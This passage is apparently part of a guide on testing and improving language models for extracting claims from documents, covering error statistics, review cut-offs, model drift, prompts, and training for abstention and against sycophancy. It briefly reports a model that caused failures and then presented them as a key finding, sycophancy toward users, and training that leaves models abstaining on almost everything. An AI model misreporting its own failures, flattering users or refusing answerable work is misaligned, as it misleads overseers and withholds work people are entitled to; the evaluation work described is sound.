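independent ones. With 20 claims from each of 25 documents and a correlation of 0.1, 500 claims are worth about 172, and the standard error of 1.4 points becomes 2.3. Taking five claims from each of 100 documents reduces it to 1.6. A simple way to allow for this is to draw whole documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, and recalculate the difference between the models. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval.

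The choice between A and B is also less certain than their weighted error totals suggest. The standard error of a count of rare, independent errors is about the square root of the count. At r = 5, A's advantage is therefore 25 with a standard error of √(5² × (10 + 25) + 80 + 30), or about 31, so it could easily be luck. By the same calculation, B is clearly better only if r is below about 1.5, and A only if r is above about 15. Testing both models on the same items would probably narrow the uncertain range between these values, and clustering of errors by document would widen it. If r is in that range, the curator can label more documents or choose the cheaper model.

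Luck matters more when there are many candidates. If ten models all have a true error rate of 5%, the best of them on 500 items will typically have a measured error rate of about 3.5%. The curator should confirm the winner's score on the held-back part of the test set.

### Deciding what a person should check

A curator can also send only the doubtful entries to a person. This requires a score for each entry, such as a support checker's score or the share of repeated runs that agree. Checking an entry is worthwhile if

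chance of an error × share of errors that reviewers catch × cost of an error > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and each missed error later wastes an hour of someone's time. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.25%.

A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right, so the curator has to find the actual error rates from labelled entries:

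| Score | Entries | Wrong | Error rate | Minutes to check | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 600 | 6 | 1% | 1,800 | 288 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 600 | 384 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 120 | 12 | 10% | 360 | 576 |
| Below 0.6 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 240 | 1,152 |

People should check entries that score below 0.8. They will read 200 entries and catch about 29 of the 50 errors. Moving the cut-off to 0.9 would take another 600 minutes and save only 384. The average error rate among all entries below 0.9 is misleading here. It is 11%, well above the break-even rate of 6.25%, but it includes the entries below 0.8, where errors are more common.

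The cut-off depends on how much time an error wastes. If an error wastes two hours instead of one, checking becomes worthwhile above an error rate of 3.1%, and people should also check the entries scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Eight errors in 200 entries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so the curator should label more entries near the cut-off before relying on it. Reviewers who miss one error in five would leave 10 errors in the record even if they read all 1,000 entries.

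Human review can also change which model is better, because reviewers have no entry to check when a model omits something. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the unsupported claims from models A and B. A's 10 fall to 4 and B's 25 fall to 10, while the omissions stay at 80 and 30. The break-even value of r rises from 3.3 to 8.3. If an unsupported claim is as bad as five omissions, B's remaining errors are now as bad as 80 omissions and A's are as bad as 100, which reverses the earlier result. B's output may take longer to check, and the curator should count that time against it. Still, a curator with good reviewers has reason to prefer the model that leaves less out.

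### Leaderboards as a first filter

Building a test takes work, so a curator can reasonably use public rankings to pick a few candidates. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Epoch also revises the overall scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, so the revision to its score was as large as the gap between the two models. They also report that Epoch, in its latest reviews of other benchmarks, judged one sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

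Epoch has also tested models on work its own staff do. Its October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders marked the output against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the requirements met. It still counts 65% as a failed task, because a supervisor would have rejected or sent back all of those outputs.

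The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A model used for curation could make a similar mistake by recording a document that failed to load as containing no claims.

By November, both developers had released new versions, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met the employee standard on any task. Among other problems, the models struggled to pick out key findings in research tasks, which curation also requires.

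The 17-point gap is less precise than it looks. Requirements within one task aren't independent, like claims within one document, so a test with about a dozen tasks has a small effective sample. Epoch's work also isn't curation, but the result shows that two models can tie on an index and still differ greatly on a particular job. In the same month, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis published results from its own test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering.

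Closed-book tests such as AA-Omniscience can help curators shortlist models, since they penalise guessing. The shortlist should include at least one cheaper model, because the most capable model overall may not be the best at a narrow extraction task. Curators should then choose from the shortlist using the results of their own test.

### How long a published finding lasts

Published studies can suggest which failures to test for, but many of those failures have faded. In November 2026, Queen and Zou (*The shelf life of LLM findings*) re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

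For each finding, they tested every model with the same set-up and measured the effect relative to the one in the original paper. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported, and 0 means it is gone. They then fitted a trend line to these values against the models' release dates and classified the finding by the line's value on 30 September 2026. A finding counts as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains.

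| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Fabricated citations; abandoning correct answers when challenged; missing facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Hallucination in niche subjects; invented software packages; judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges' preference for their own answers; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven choice of "random" numbers |

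Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had clearly weakened. One came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, made up 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation, though some other models still did.

Queen and Zou note that the verdicts describe a trend across models, so an expired finding may still hold for a particular model. This matters to a curator who uses a small or older model to save money. The cut-off is also relative, at a fifth of the original effect. If the measured effect is the share of fabricated citations, a finding of 55% would count as expired at 11%, but one invented citation in nine is still too many for any reference work.

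A failure that no longer appears in the original test may also persist in a harder form. Models now rarely invent papers, but in HalluHard the models with web search often cited real papers for claims those papers don't contain. The original tests of how models respond to a challenge now show little effect, but several 2026 models gave in on most false assumptions when SPINE's simulated user kept arguing for 25 turns. Developers may have trained their models on the best-known failures, such as miscounting the letters in a word, and a model could then pass the published test without improving much on similar problems. A curator should therefore write new versions of old tests.

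The 50 findings are not a random sample of research on language models. Widely cited findings are often striking, and striking effects tend to shrink when measured again, even if nothing has changed. The 44% therefore describes only these findings and can't be used to estimate how likely another paper is to be out of date. Three strengthened findings are also too few to conclude much about why some effects grow. Judges' stronger preference for their own answers may be partly justified if those answers are better.

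The pattern is still useful for planning tests. The failures that disappeared were mostly failures of capability, while those that lasted mostly concern preferences and judgement. A curator can expect a new model to be better at finding and copying facts, but has less reason to expect a reduction in sycophancy or in the model's bias towards its own answers when it is used as a judge.

Published scores also lag behind model releases. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would help only a little, because of the journal articles that came out after a successor and had a usable manuscript history, 80.6% reached the journal when the successor was already out. A successor doesn't make the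 older result wrong, as Gabashvili notes, but the result applies only to the model that was tested. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The paper made this claim about generative AI in general but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a limitation that its authors acknowledge.

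*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) suggests dating each claim separately instead of treating a whole paper as current or obsolete. Scores, rankings and statements about what AI cannot do go out of date fastest. A pattern of errors may last after the score has changed, so it is worth re-testing a few typical failures. Findings about people, such as whether they trust a model, often change more slowly. A claim like "language models score 68%" soon becomes false unless it names the model and date, as in "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024".

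### Models that change or disappear

A model can also change while keeping the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A grader marked positive behaviours in the replies, such as disagreeing with the user, and negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

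They ran these conversations in early October 2025 through gpt-5-chat-latest, an OpenAI endpoint (an address to which software sends requests) that gives developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. They compared the results with the same endpoint's mid-August results on SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. The August replies showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October the positive outweighed the negative by a similar factor.

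Differences in how the researchers carried out the two separate runs could explain some of the change. But GPT-4o's endpoint behaved about the same on both dates, so a change to the GPT-5 endpoint is the more likely explanation. The word "latest" in the GPT-5 endpoint's name also indicates that OpenAI may replace the model behind it. A curator should choose a dated version where the provider offers one. The study concerned troubled conversations, so it doesn't show whether the endpoint became better or worse at extracting claims.

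Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the endpoint as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI presents the two as equivalent. Curators should therefore test a model through the route they will use for the real work, because a test in the chat window is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a program that calls the endpoint.

Other models seem stable. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, starting shortly after its launch. Average accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, with no statistically significant change.

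That test could have missed a considerable change, because it could reliably detect only drops of about 6.6 points or more in a ten-day period. In a trial run, NinjaHawk replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5, and accuracy alone did not reliably reveal the swap. Answer length was a better indicator, as Opus 5 produced about 23% fewer tokens than Opus 5.5, and setting Opus 5.5 to low effort cut its output by 62%. A curator can easily record answer length, but a shorter answer is only a reason to investigate and doesn't show that quality has dropped.

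NinjaHawk chose the questions from 2,336 candidates. The model was always right or always wrong on about 97% of the candidates, so those questions would have been little help in detecting small changes. Choosing questions that a model only sometimes gets right makes a test more sensitive, but it also tends to select faulty ones. Among 80 of the chosen questions, NinjaHawk later found eight with apparently wrong answer keys and about 30 that were ambiguous. A curator who selects questions this way should recheck the answers before using them.

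Providers also withdraw models altogether. When Sarkar queried the 15 models named in that study again on 17 August 2026, ten were no longer available. Wolfrath and colleagues list 83 biomedical publications that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had scheduled the model for retirement on 20 October 2026, which left an average of 322 days after publication to repeat the studies on it. A curator who downloads an open model's weights can keep running the model after a hosting service drops it.

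A replacement model needs its own test, even if it comes from the same family as the old one. *The Moving Target* tested three generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than chance would explain.

### A re-testing routine

The routine starts with a record of what was tested. In Iacono's audit of 40 studies, only seven identified the exact model version, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Based on Iacono's reporting list, a curator should record:

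- the exact version, the provider and the access route
- the dates of the runs and the number of repetitions
- the full prompt, the sampling settings and the effort setting
- any search tools or document collections the model could use
- the version of the model judge, if there was one

Each entry in the record should also include the version of the model that produced it. If someone later finds a fault in one version, software can list every entry that version produced.

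The curator then needs a test that stays the same from one run to the next, and needs to save every output to compare a new model with a withdrawn one on the same items. The judge has to stay the same too. If its version changes, the curator should regrade the old outputs with the new judge, because otherwise a change in grading could look like a change in the model.

What to re-run depends on what changed. *Version Drift*, a newsletter article, distinguishes several causes of a changed score that need different responses. The table adapts its advice to curation and adds the prompt and settings:

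| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | Run the whole test on the new version and compare it with the old one, item by item |
| The prompt, the effort setting or a tool | Run the whole test again |
| The collection that the software searches | Check whether it still finds the right documents |
| The grading rules, or an error in the scoring | Grade the saved outputs again, with no new runs |
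| The kind of documents being curated | Label new items and add them as a separate set |

An item-by-item comparison can reveal problems that the totals don't show. Suppose the old and new models each make 30 errors on the test, but 15 of the new model's errors are ones the old model didn't make. The curator should read those 15 before switching, because they may be more serious than the errors they replaced, for example if the old model dropped dates and the new one invents them. The curator should also recalculate the cut-off for human review, because a score of 0.8 may correspond to a different error rate with the new model.

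Since a provider may change a model without notice, part of the test should also run on a schedule, along with a check on answer length. If the curator runs this shorter test every week and investigates any difference large enough that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, a model that never changes will still cause two or three false alarms a year. A 1% threshold reduces that to about one every two years, but the test will miss more of the small changes. After an alarm, it makes sense to repeat the test with more items. If the difference remains, a person should review new entries until the curator has run the full test.

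## Changing the workflow or the model to reduce errors

Once a test shows which errors a model makes, a curator can try to reduce them. Changing the prompt is cheapest, while retraining the model and paying people to read its output are the most expensive options. Many fixes reduce one kind of error but increase another, so the curator has to measure both.

### Changes to the prompt and settings

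The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to leave the curator's expectation out of the prompt. Real evidence, such as a list of the wells the university team tested, should stay in as a labelled document, because models give it less weight when it looks like the user's opinion. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models evidence for the right answer after the models had answered wrongly. The models corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes on average when the prompt called the evidence "a reference note", and between 40% and 56% when the same text began with "I think".

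Turning off stored user profiles may also reduce sycophancy. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), an explicit profile did more than other user context to make answers match the user's identity. Only 5.5% of the sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, so deleting one revealing detail, such as the user's campaign against lead pipes, probably won't be enough. Jain and Park found that some models, including GPT 5.1, did not become more sycophantic when given the user's context. But a curator loses little by turning the profile off, since useful formatting preferences can go in the prompt.

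To reduce invented values, the prompt can allow the answer "not stated". Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured what this costs. They hid made-up facts in long texts condensed from Balzac's novels and asked four models about them, with and without an instruction to admit when the text lacked the answer. In the table, a faithfulness of 100% means that the model made nothing up:

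| | Facts found, without instruction | Facts found, with instruction | Faithfulness, without | Faithfulness, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |

The instruction helped DeepSeek with almost no downside and did little for Gemini or Claude. It made GPT-5-mini invent much less but also miss more facts that were in the text. On the longest texts GPT-5-mini could take, the share of facts it found fell from 89% to 72%. It performed much better below about 100,000 tokens, which is another reason to process documents one at a time.

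A needless abstention is a "not stated" where the document does give the answer. Suppose a model fills in 500 fields, and the documents contain the answers to 400 of them:

| | Before allowing "not stated" | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the document: correct | 380 | 360 |
| Answer in the document: wrong | 16 | 12 |
| Answer in the document: left blank | 4 | 28 |
| No answer in the document: invented value | 40 | 10 |
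| No answer in the document: left blank | 60 | 90 |

The change removes 34 false entries but adds 24 blanks where the document has the answer, raising the total of such blanks from 4 to 28. It is worthwhile if a false entry does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a missing one, which will be true of most records. A curator who counted only invented values would not notice the added blanks.

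Requiring the model to quote the source exactly before each claim is meant to reduce unsupported claims. Software can check that the quotation exists, and a reviewer can read it in seconds. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested a related prompt for checking legal citations, which told models to look for the quoted words on the cited page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. Recall on hard cases rose by between 9.7 and 27.8 percentage points on one set of citations and by between 6.5 and 35.5 on another. GPT-5 improved by 10.5 points even on cases without a verbatim quotation, so the gain doesn't come only from matching words.

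Requiring a supporting quotation for every claim can increase omissions, because some claims rest on a table or on several passages and have no single sentence to quote. The prompt should therefore accept several quotations, or a table's heading, row and column. A model can also copy a real sentence that doesn't support its claim, so someone still has to check that each quotation supports the claim.

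### Supplying the sources

Collecting documents takes more work than editing a prompt, but it can make a much larger difference. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale, which runs from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information". In one condition, software also gave them the six most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles:

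| Accuracy | Model alone | With web search | With curated summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |

Web search helped the GPT models a lot, and nearly half of their answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim. It didn't help Gemini, which almost never cited a page. Without sources, reasoning models did only slightly better than standard ones.

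The curated summaries made the task much easier than curation usually is, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so a model could often succeed by finding it and copying the label. Even so, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, was right only 41% of the time with the summaries. The experiment is good evidence that capable models use a relevant document when they have one, but weak evidence that they can work out a verdict from raw sources.

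The low scores without sources may understate how well the models judge claims, because a model that labels a "pants on fire" claim "false" is counted as wrong even though it is right in substance. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports an average accuracy gain of 233%, but that figure is the relative increase in macro F1, which rose from 0.26 to 0.90 for GPT-4o.

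Supplying sources doesn't stop a model from answering when those sources are insufficient. When the search failed to retrieve the matching summary, models often gave a verdict instead of choosing "not enough information". A curator who builds a document collection should therefore test some questions with the relevant document removed.

### A separate step that looks for errors

A model tends to miss errors in an entry it has just written. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models failed on average to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared as outside input. Forcing the reply to include a word that signals a correction reduced this failure rate by 89.3%. The effect may extend to sycophancy, since Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that telling a model to begin with "wait a minute" makes it more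 critical.

These results suggest moving the check to a new conversation, where the model sees only the finished text. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors:

| Review | Planted errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
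| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new conversation was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one, but not clearly better than reviewing only once in the old one. About two-thirds of the new conversation's findings matched no planted error, though some may have been genuine faults in the original texts. The checking step should therefore flag entries without rewriting them.

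A prompt that asks the model to find errors also helps, but the model still misses most of them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), such a prompt raised the share of errors detected by two older models from 12.1% to 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any errors that reversed a trend. For curation, the checking conversation should include the source as well as the entry, and the prompt should name specific checks, such as whether the units match. Fox and colleagues found with medical notes that listing the source's facts first also helps the model find omissions.

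### Training a model to abstain

Retraining is an option mainly for people who run an open model. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers can make guessing worse, because none of the examples shows the model abstaining. A method called R-Tuning also trains the model on questions it can't answer, with their answers replaced by "I don't know".

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training makes responses that score above the average for that question more likely. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model gives three wrong answers and abstains once, the average is −0.75, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If abstentions also scored −1, all four responses would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them.

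Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of training. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Factuality preferences (RLKF) | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
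| Reinforcement learning, only correct answers rewarded | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, wrong answers penalised more than abstentions | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

RLKF uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer correct answers or suitable abstentions over errors. It reduced wrong answers by about 13 points without reducing correct ones. Rewarding only correct answers produced the highest accuracy but almost eliminated abstention, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that such scoring encourages guessing.

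The three-way reward can also make a model too cautious. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that early in training, the model learns about abstaining mostly from groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention scores above average in every such group, so the model may start abstaining on everything before it learns which questions it can answer.

Their method, KARL, rewards abstention only if every answer in the group is wrong or an abstention. If at least one answer is correct, an abstention costs as much as an error. An initial stage also trains partly on a reward for correct answers alone, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

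| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Three-way reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

The three-way reward nearly eliminated wrong answers but lost 16.8 points of correct ones. KARL recovered those, at the price of 5.5 points more wrong answers. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs r, the two methods score the same when

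57.7 − 9.5r = 39.0 − 4.0r

so r is 3.4. KARL is better below that value, and the more cautious model is better above it. One possible reason for KARL's extra errors is that a single lucky guess is enough for the training to treat a question as one the model can answer.

The size of the loss also depends on the details of the training. On another question set, NQ, Gao and colleagues found that the three-way reward lowered the same model's correct answers from 38.7% to 34.9%. In Wei and colleagues' own test without retrieval, correct answers barely changed, going from 43.9% to 43.8%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstention controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

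### Training against sycophancy

A method from 2023 fine-tunes a model on synthetic examples in which the correct answer stays the same whatever opinion the user expresses. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated this with SmolLM, a very small model, and sycophancy fell from 24% to 1% on 100 test questions. The test questions were the same kind as the training questions. The result also doesn't show whether the model still accepted valid corrections.

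Ma and colleagues tested for that side effect. They used pairs of preferred and rejected replies to train models to keep a correct answer under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained Llama 3.1 8B gave in to unsupported pressure 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes in response to evidence about 50 points less often. A curator would usually be worse off with the trained model, because it would resist correction from documents as well as pressure from the user.

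On questions about obscure subjects, though, the same training made Llama both firmer under pressure and better at using evidence. After training, Qwen3-8B, which had already resisted pressure well, gave in more often on all four question sets. Training for both goals together avoided the large loss on the fact-checking questions, but performance on one goal still got worse in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

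Asking a model to reason step by step takes less work than training it, but may not help. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that it often made sycophancy worse, while reinforcement learning on the reasoning itself reduced sycophancy more than supervised fine-tuning did. The models tested are now old, and newer ones trained to reason may behave differently.

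### A small model for one step

Training a small model for a single step is easier than changing a model's general behaviour. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. The researchers used a strong language model to label examples of useful passages, then fine-tuned a compact model on those labels. The compact model achieved a higher word-level F1 score for selecting passages than the much larger models they tested.

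Such a system can't invent wording, but it can choose an irrelevant passage or leave out the sentence that qualifies it. The small model may also copy the strong model's mistakes, and the curator has to test it again whenever the type of document changes. The effort makes most sense for a step that the curator repeats thousands of times on similar documents.

### Showing that a change helped

If a curator adds a quotation rule and a "not stated" option on the same day, and errors fall from 50 to 35, the total doesn't show which change helped. One of them may even have increased errors. The curator should test each change alone and then both together, because they can interact. For example, a model that can't find a suitable quotation may answer "not stated" more often with both changes than it would with either one alone.

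Each version of a workflow or model needs several runs. Song's first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that reviewing in a new conversation was better than every alternative. This was based on a single run, in which F1 was 37.2% for a new conversation and 25.7% for one review in the same conversation. The order reversed in the second run, with 25.0% for the new conversation and 28.6% for the same one. Song also found that one batch of records might not be unedited model output, excluded it, and withdrew the broader conclusion.

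Trying many changes makes false successes likely. If a curator tests ten useless changes and counts as real any difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have an effect. The curator should therefore choose a change using the development items and test it once on the held-back ones. Suppose the new prompt corrects 18 held-back items that the old one got wrong and breaks 6 that the old one got right. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

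The same test should measure the failures that the change wasn't meant to affect:

| Change | Also check for |
|---|---|
| Allowing "not stated" | Needless abstentions |
| Requiring quotations | Omitted claims, especially from tables |
| Adding a step that looks for errors | Sound entries flagged as wrong |
| Training against sycophancy | Valid corrections that the model ignores |

If the curator keeps rewriting a prompt until a model judge gives it a high score, the final prompt may produce errors the judge misses rather than fewer errors. For example, a judge that rarely detects omissions will favour a prompt that makes the model extract only easy claims. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that a judge may also share errors with the model it grades. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* notes that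 several extraction studies relied on models to assess their own output. A judge can help with everyday development, but people should label the items used to decide whether to adopt a change.

### What human reviewers miss

Human review is the most expensive remedy per claim, and reviewers make more mistakes when a machine has already suggested an answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

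Fluent writing could make this worse, but the review found no study that directly tested whether it does. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study of people evaluating model output, suggests that plausible wording hides errors and that the burden of checking makes reviewers less consistent.

The evidence closest to curation comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as a study's location and main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved by software, and the third had a model's explanation of the answer.

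| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per detail | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people missed many more errors when they read an explanation. The last two rows, combined with the 30% error rate, imply that they accepted about 60% of the wrong details, compared with 26% when they had the article and 19% when they had the passages. However, the group with passages also rejected about 16% of the correct details.

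The participants were members of the public, and professional curators may be more careful. The explanations were also unusually persuasive, because the model was prompted to justify each answer. Still, reviewers should see the source passage before any explanation. For summaries and lists, they should have the full document, because retrieved passages may leave out something important.

### Time saved in systematic reviews

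Despite these problems, a model and a reviewer together can match people working alone. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared the two methods in six systematic reviews that were under way at the time. Versions of Claude extracted data from 63 studies and a person checked the results, while other reviewers extracted the same data without AI:

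| | AI with human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the correct data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Omissions were the most common error with both methods. The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than its published confidence interval suggests. The interval is about as wide as it would be if all 9,341 data items were independent, but they came from only 63 studies. The time saved is therefore a stronger reason to use the method than the gain in accuracy.

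Smaller studies had similar results but provide weaker evidence. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* tested LEADS, a model specialised for medical papers, with two researchers. With LEADS, their accuracy was 85% rather than 80%, and each task took 27% less time. A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a time saving of about 23%, but this could be due to chance.

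Studies that report much larger time savings usually leave out the human check. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a model took about 10 hours for work that took two sets of reviewers 116 hours, with an average accuracy of 92%, and the researchers recommend that a person verify its answers. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, reports a lower average extraction accuracy of 73%, and a quarter of the extracted cost data was wrong. A curator should therefore measure the time saved on their own documents, counting the time people spend checking.

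### A worked audit plan

Suppose a record contains 10,000 claims from 1,000 documents, and checking one claim takes three minutes. The curator could divide the work like this:

1. Software checks every quotation and returns failures for correction.
2. People review the 1,500 entries with the most warning signs, such as disagreement between runs or a low support score. This takes 75 hours.
3. People check 300 randomly chosen claims from the other 8,500, which takes 15 hours.
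4. People read 30 random documents and list the claims before they see the record, to measure omissions.

The size of the random sample determines how much a clean result proves. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A sample with no errors therefore shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 85 wrong claims among the 8,500. To lower the limit to 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors.

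This assumes that reviewers notice every error. To test this, the curator can add 30 claims with known errors to the batch without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and remove them afterwards. If the reviewers catch 24 of the 30, or 80%, the limit after a clean sample rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Since errors cluster by document, the sample should also draw on as many documents as possible.

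If the reviewers instead find six errors in the 300 claims, the estimated error rate is 2%, or about 170 wrong claims among the 8,500. The 95% interval runs from about 60 to 370, without accounting for errors the reviewers missed. Correcting only those six would barely improve the record, so the curator should look for a common cause. If four of the six came from tables with the same layout, people should check every entry from such tables and then draw a new random sample.

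The curator should report every sample, including the ones with errors. At an error rate of 1%, a curator who drew five samples of 300 without fixing anything would have a 22% chance of getting at least one with no errors. Reporting only that sample could mislead readers.
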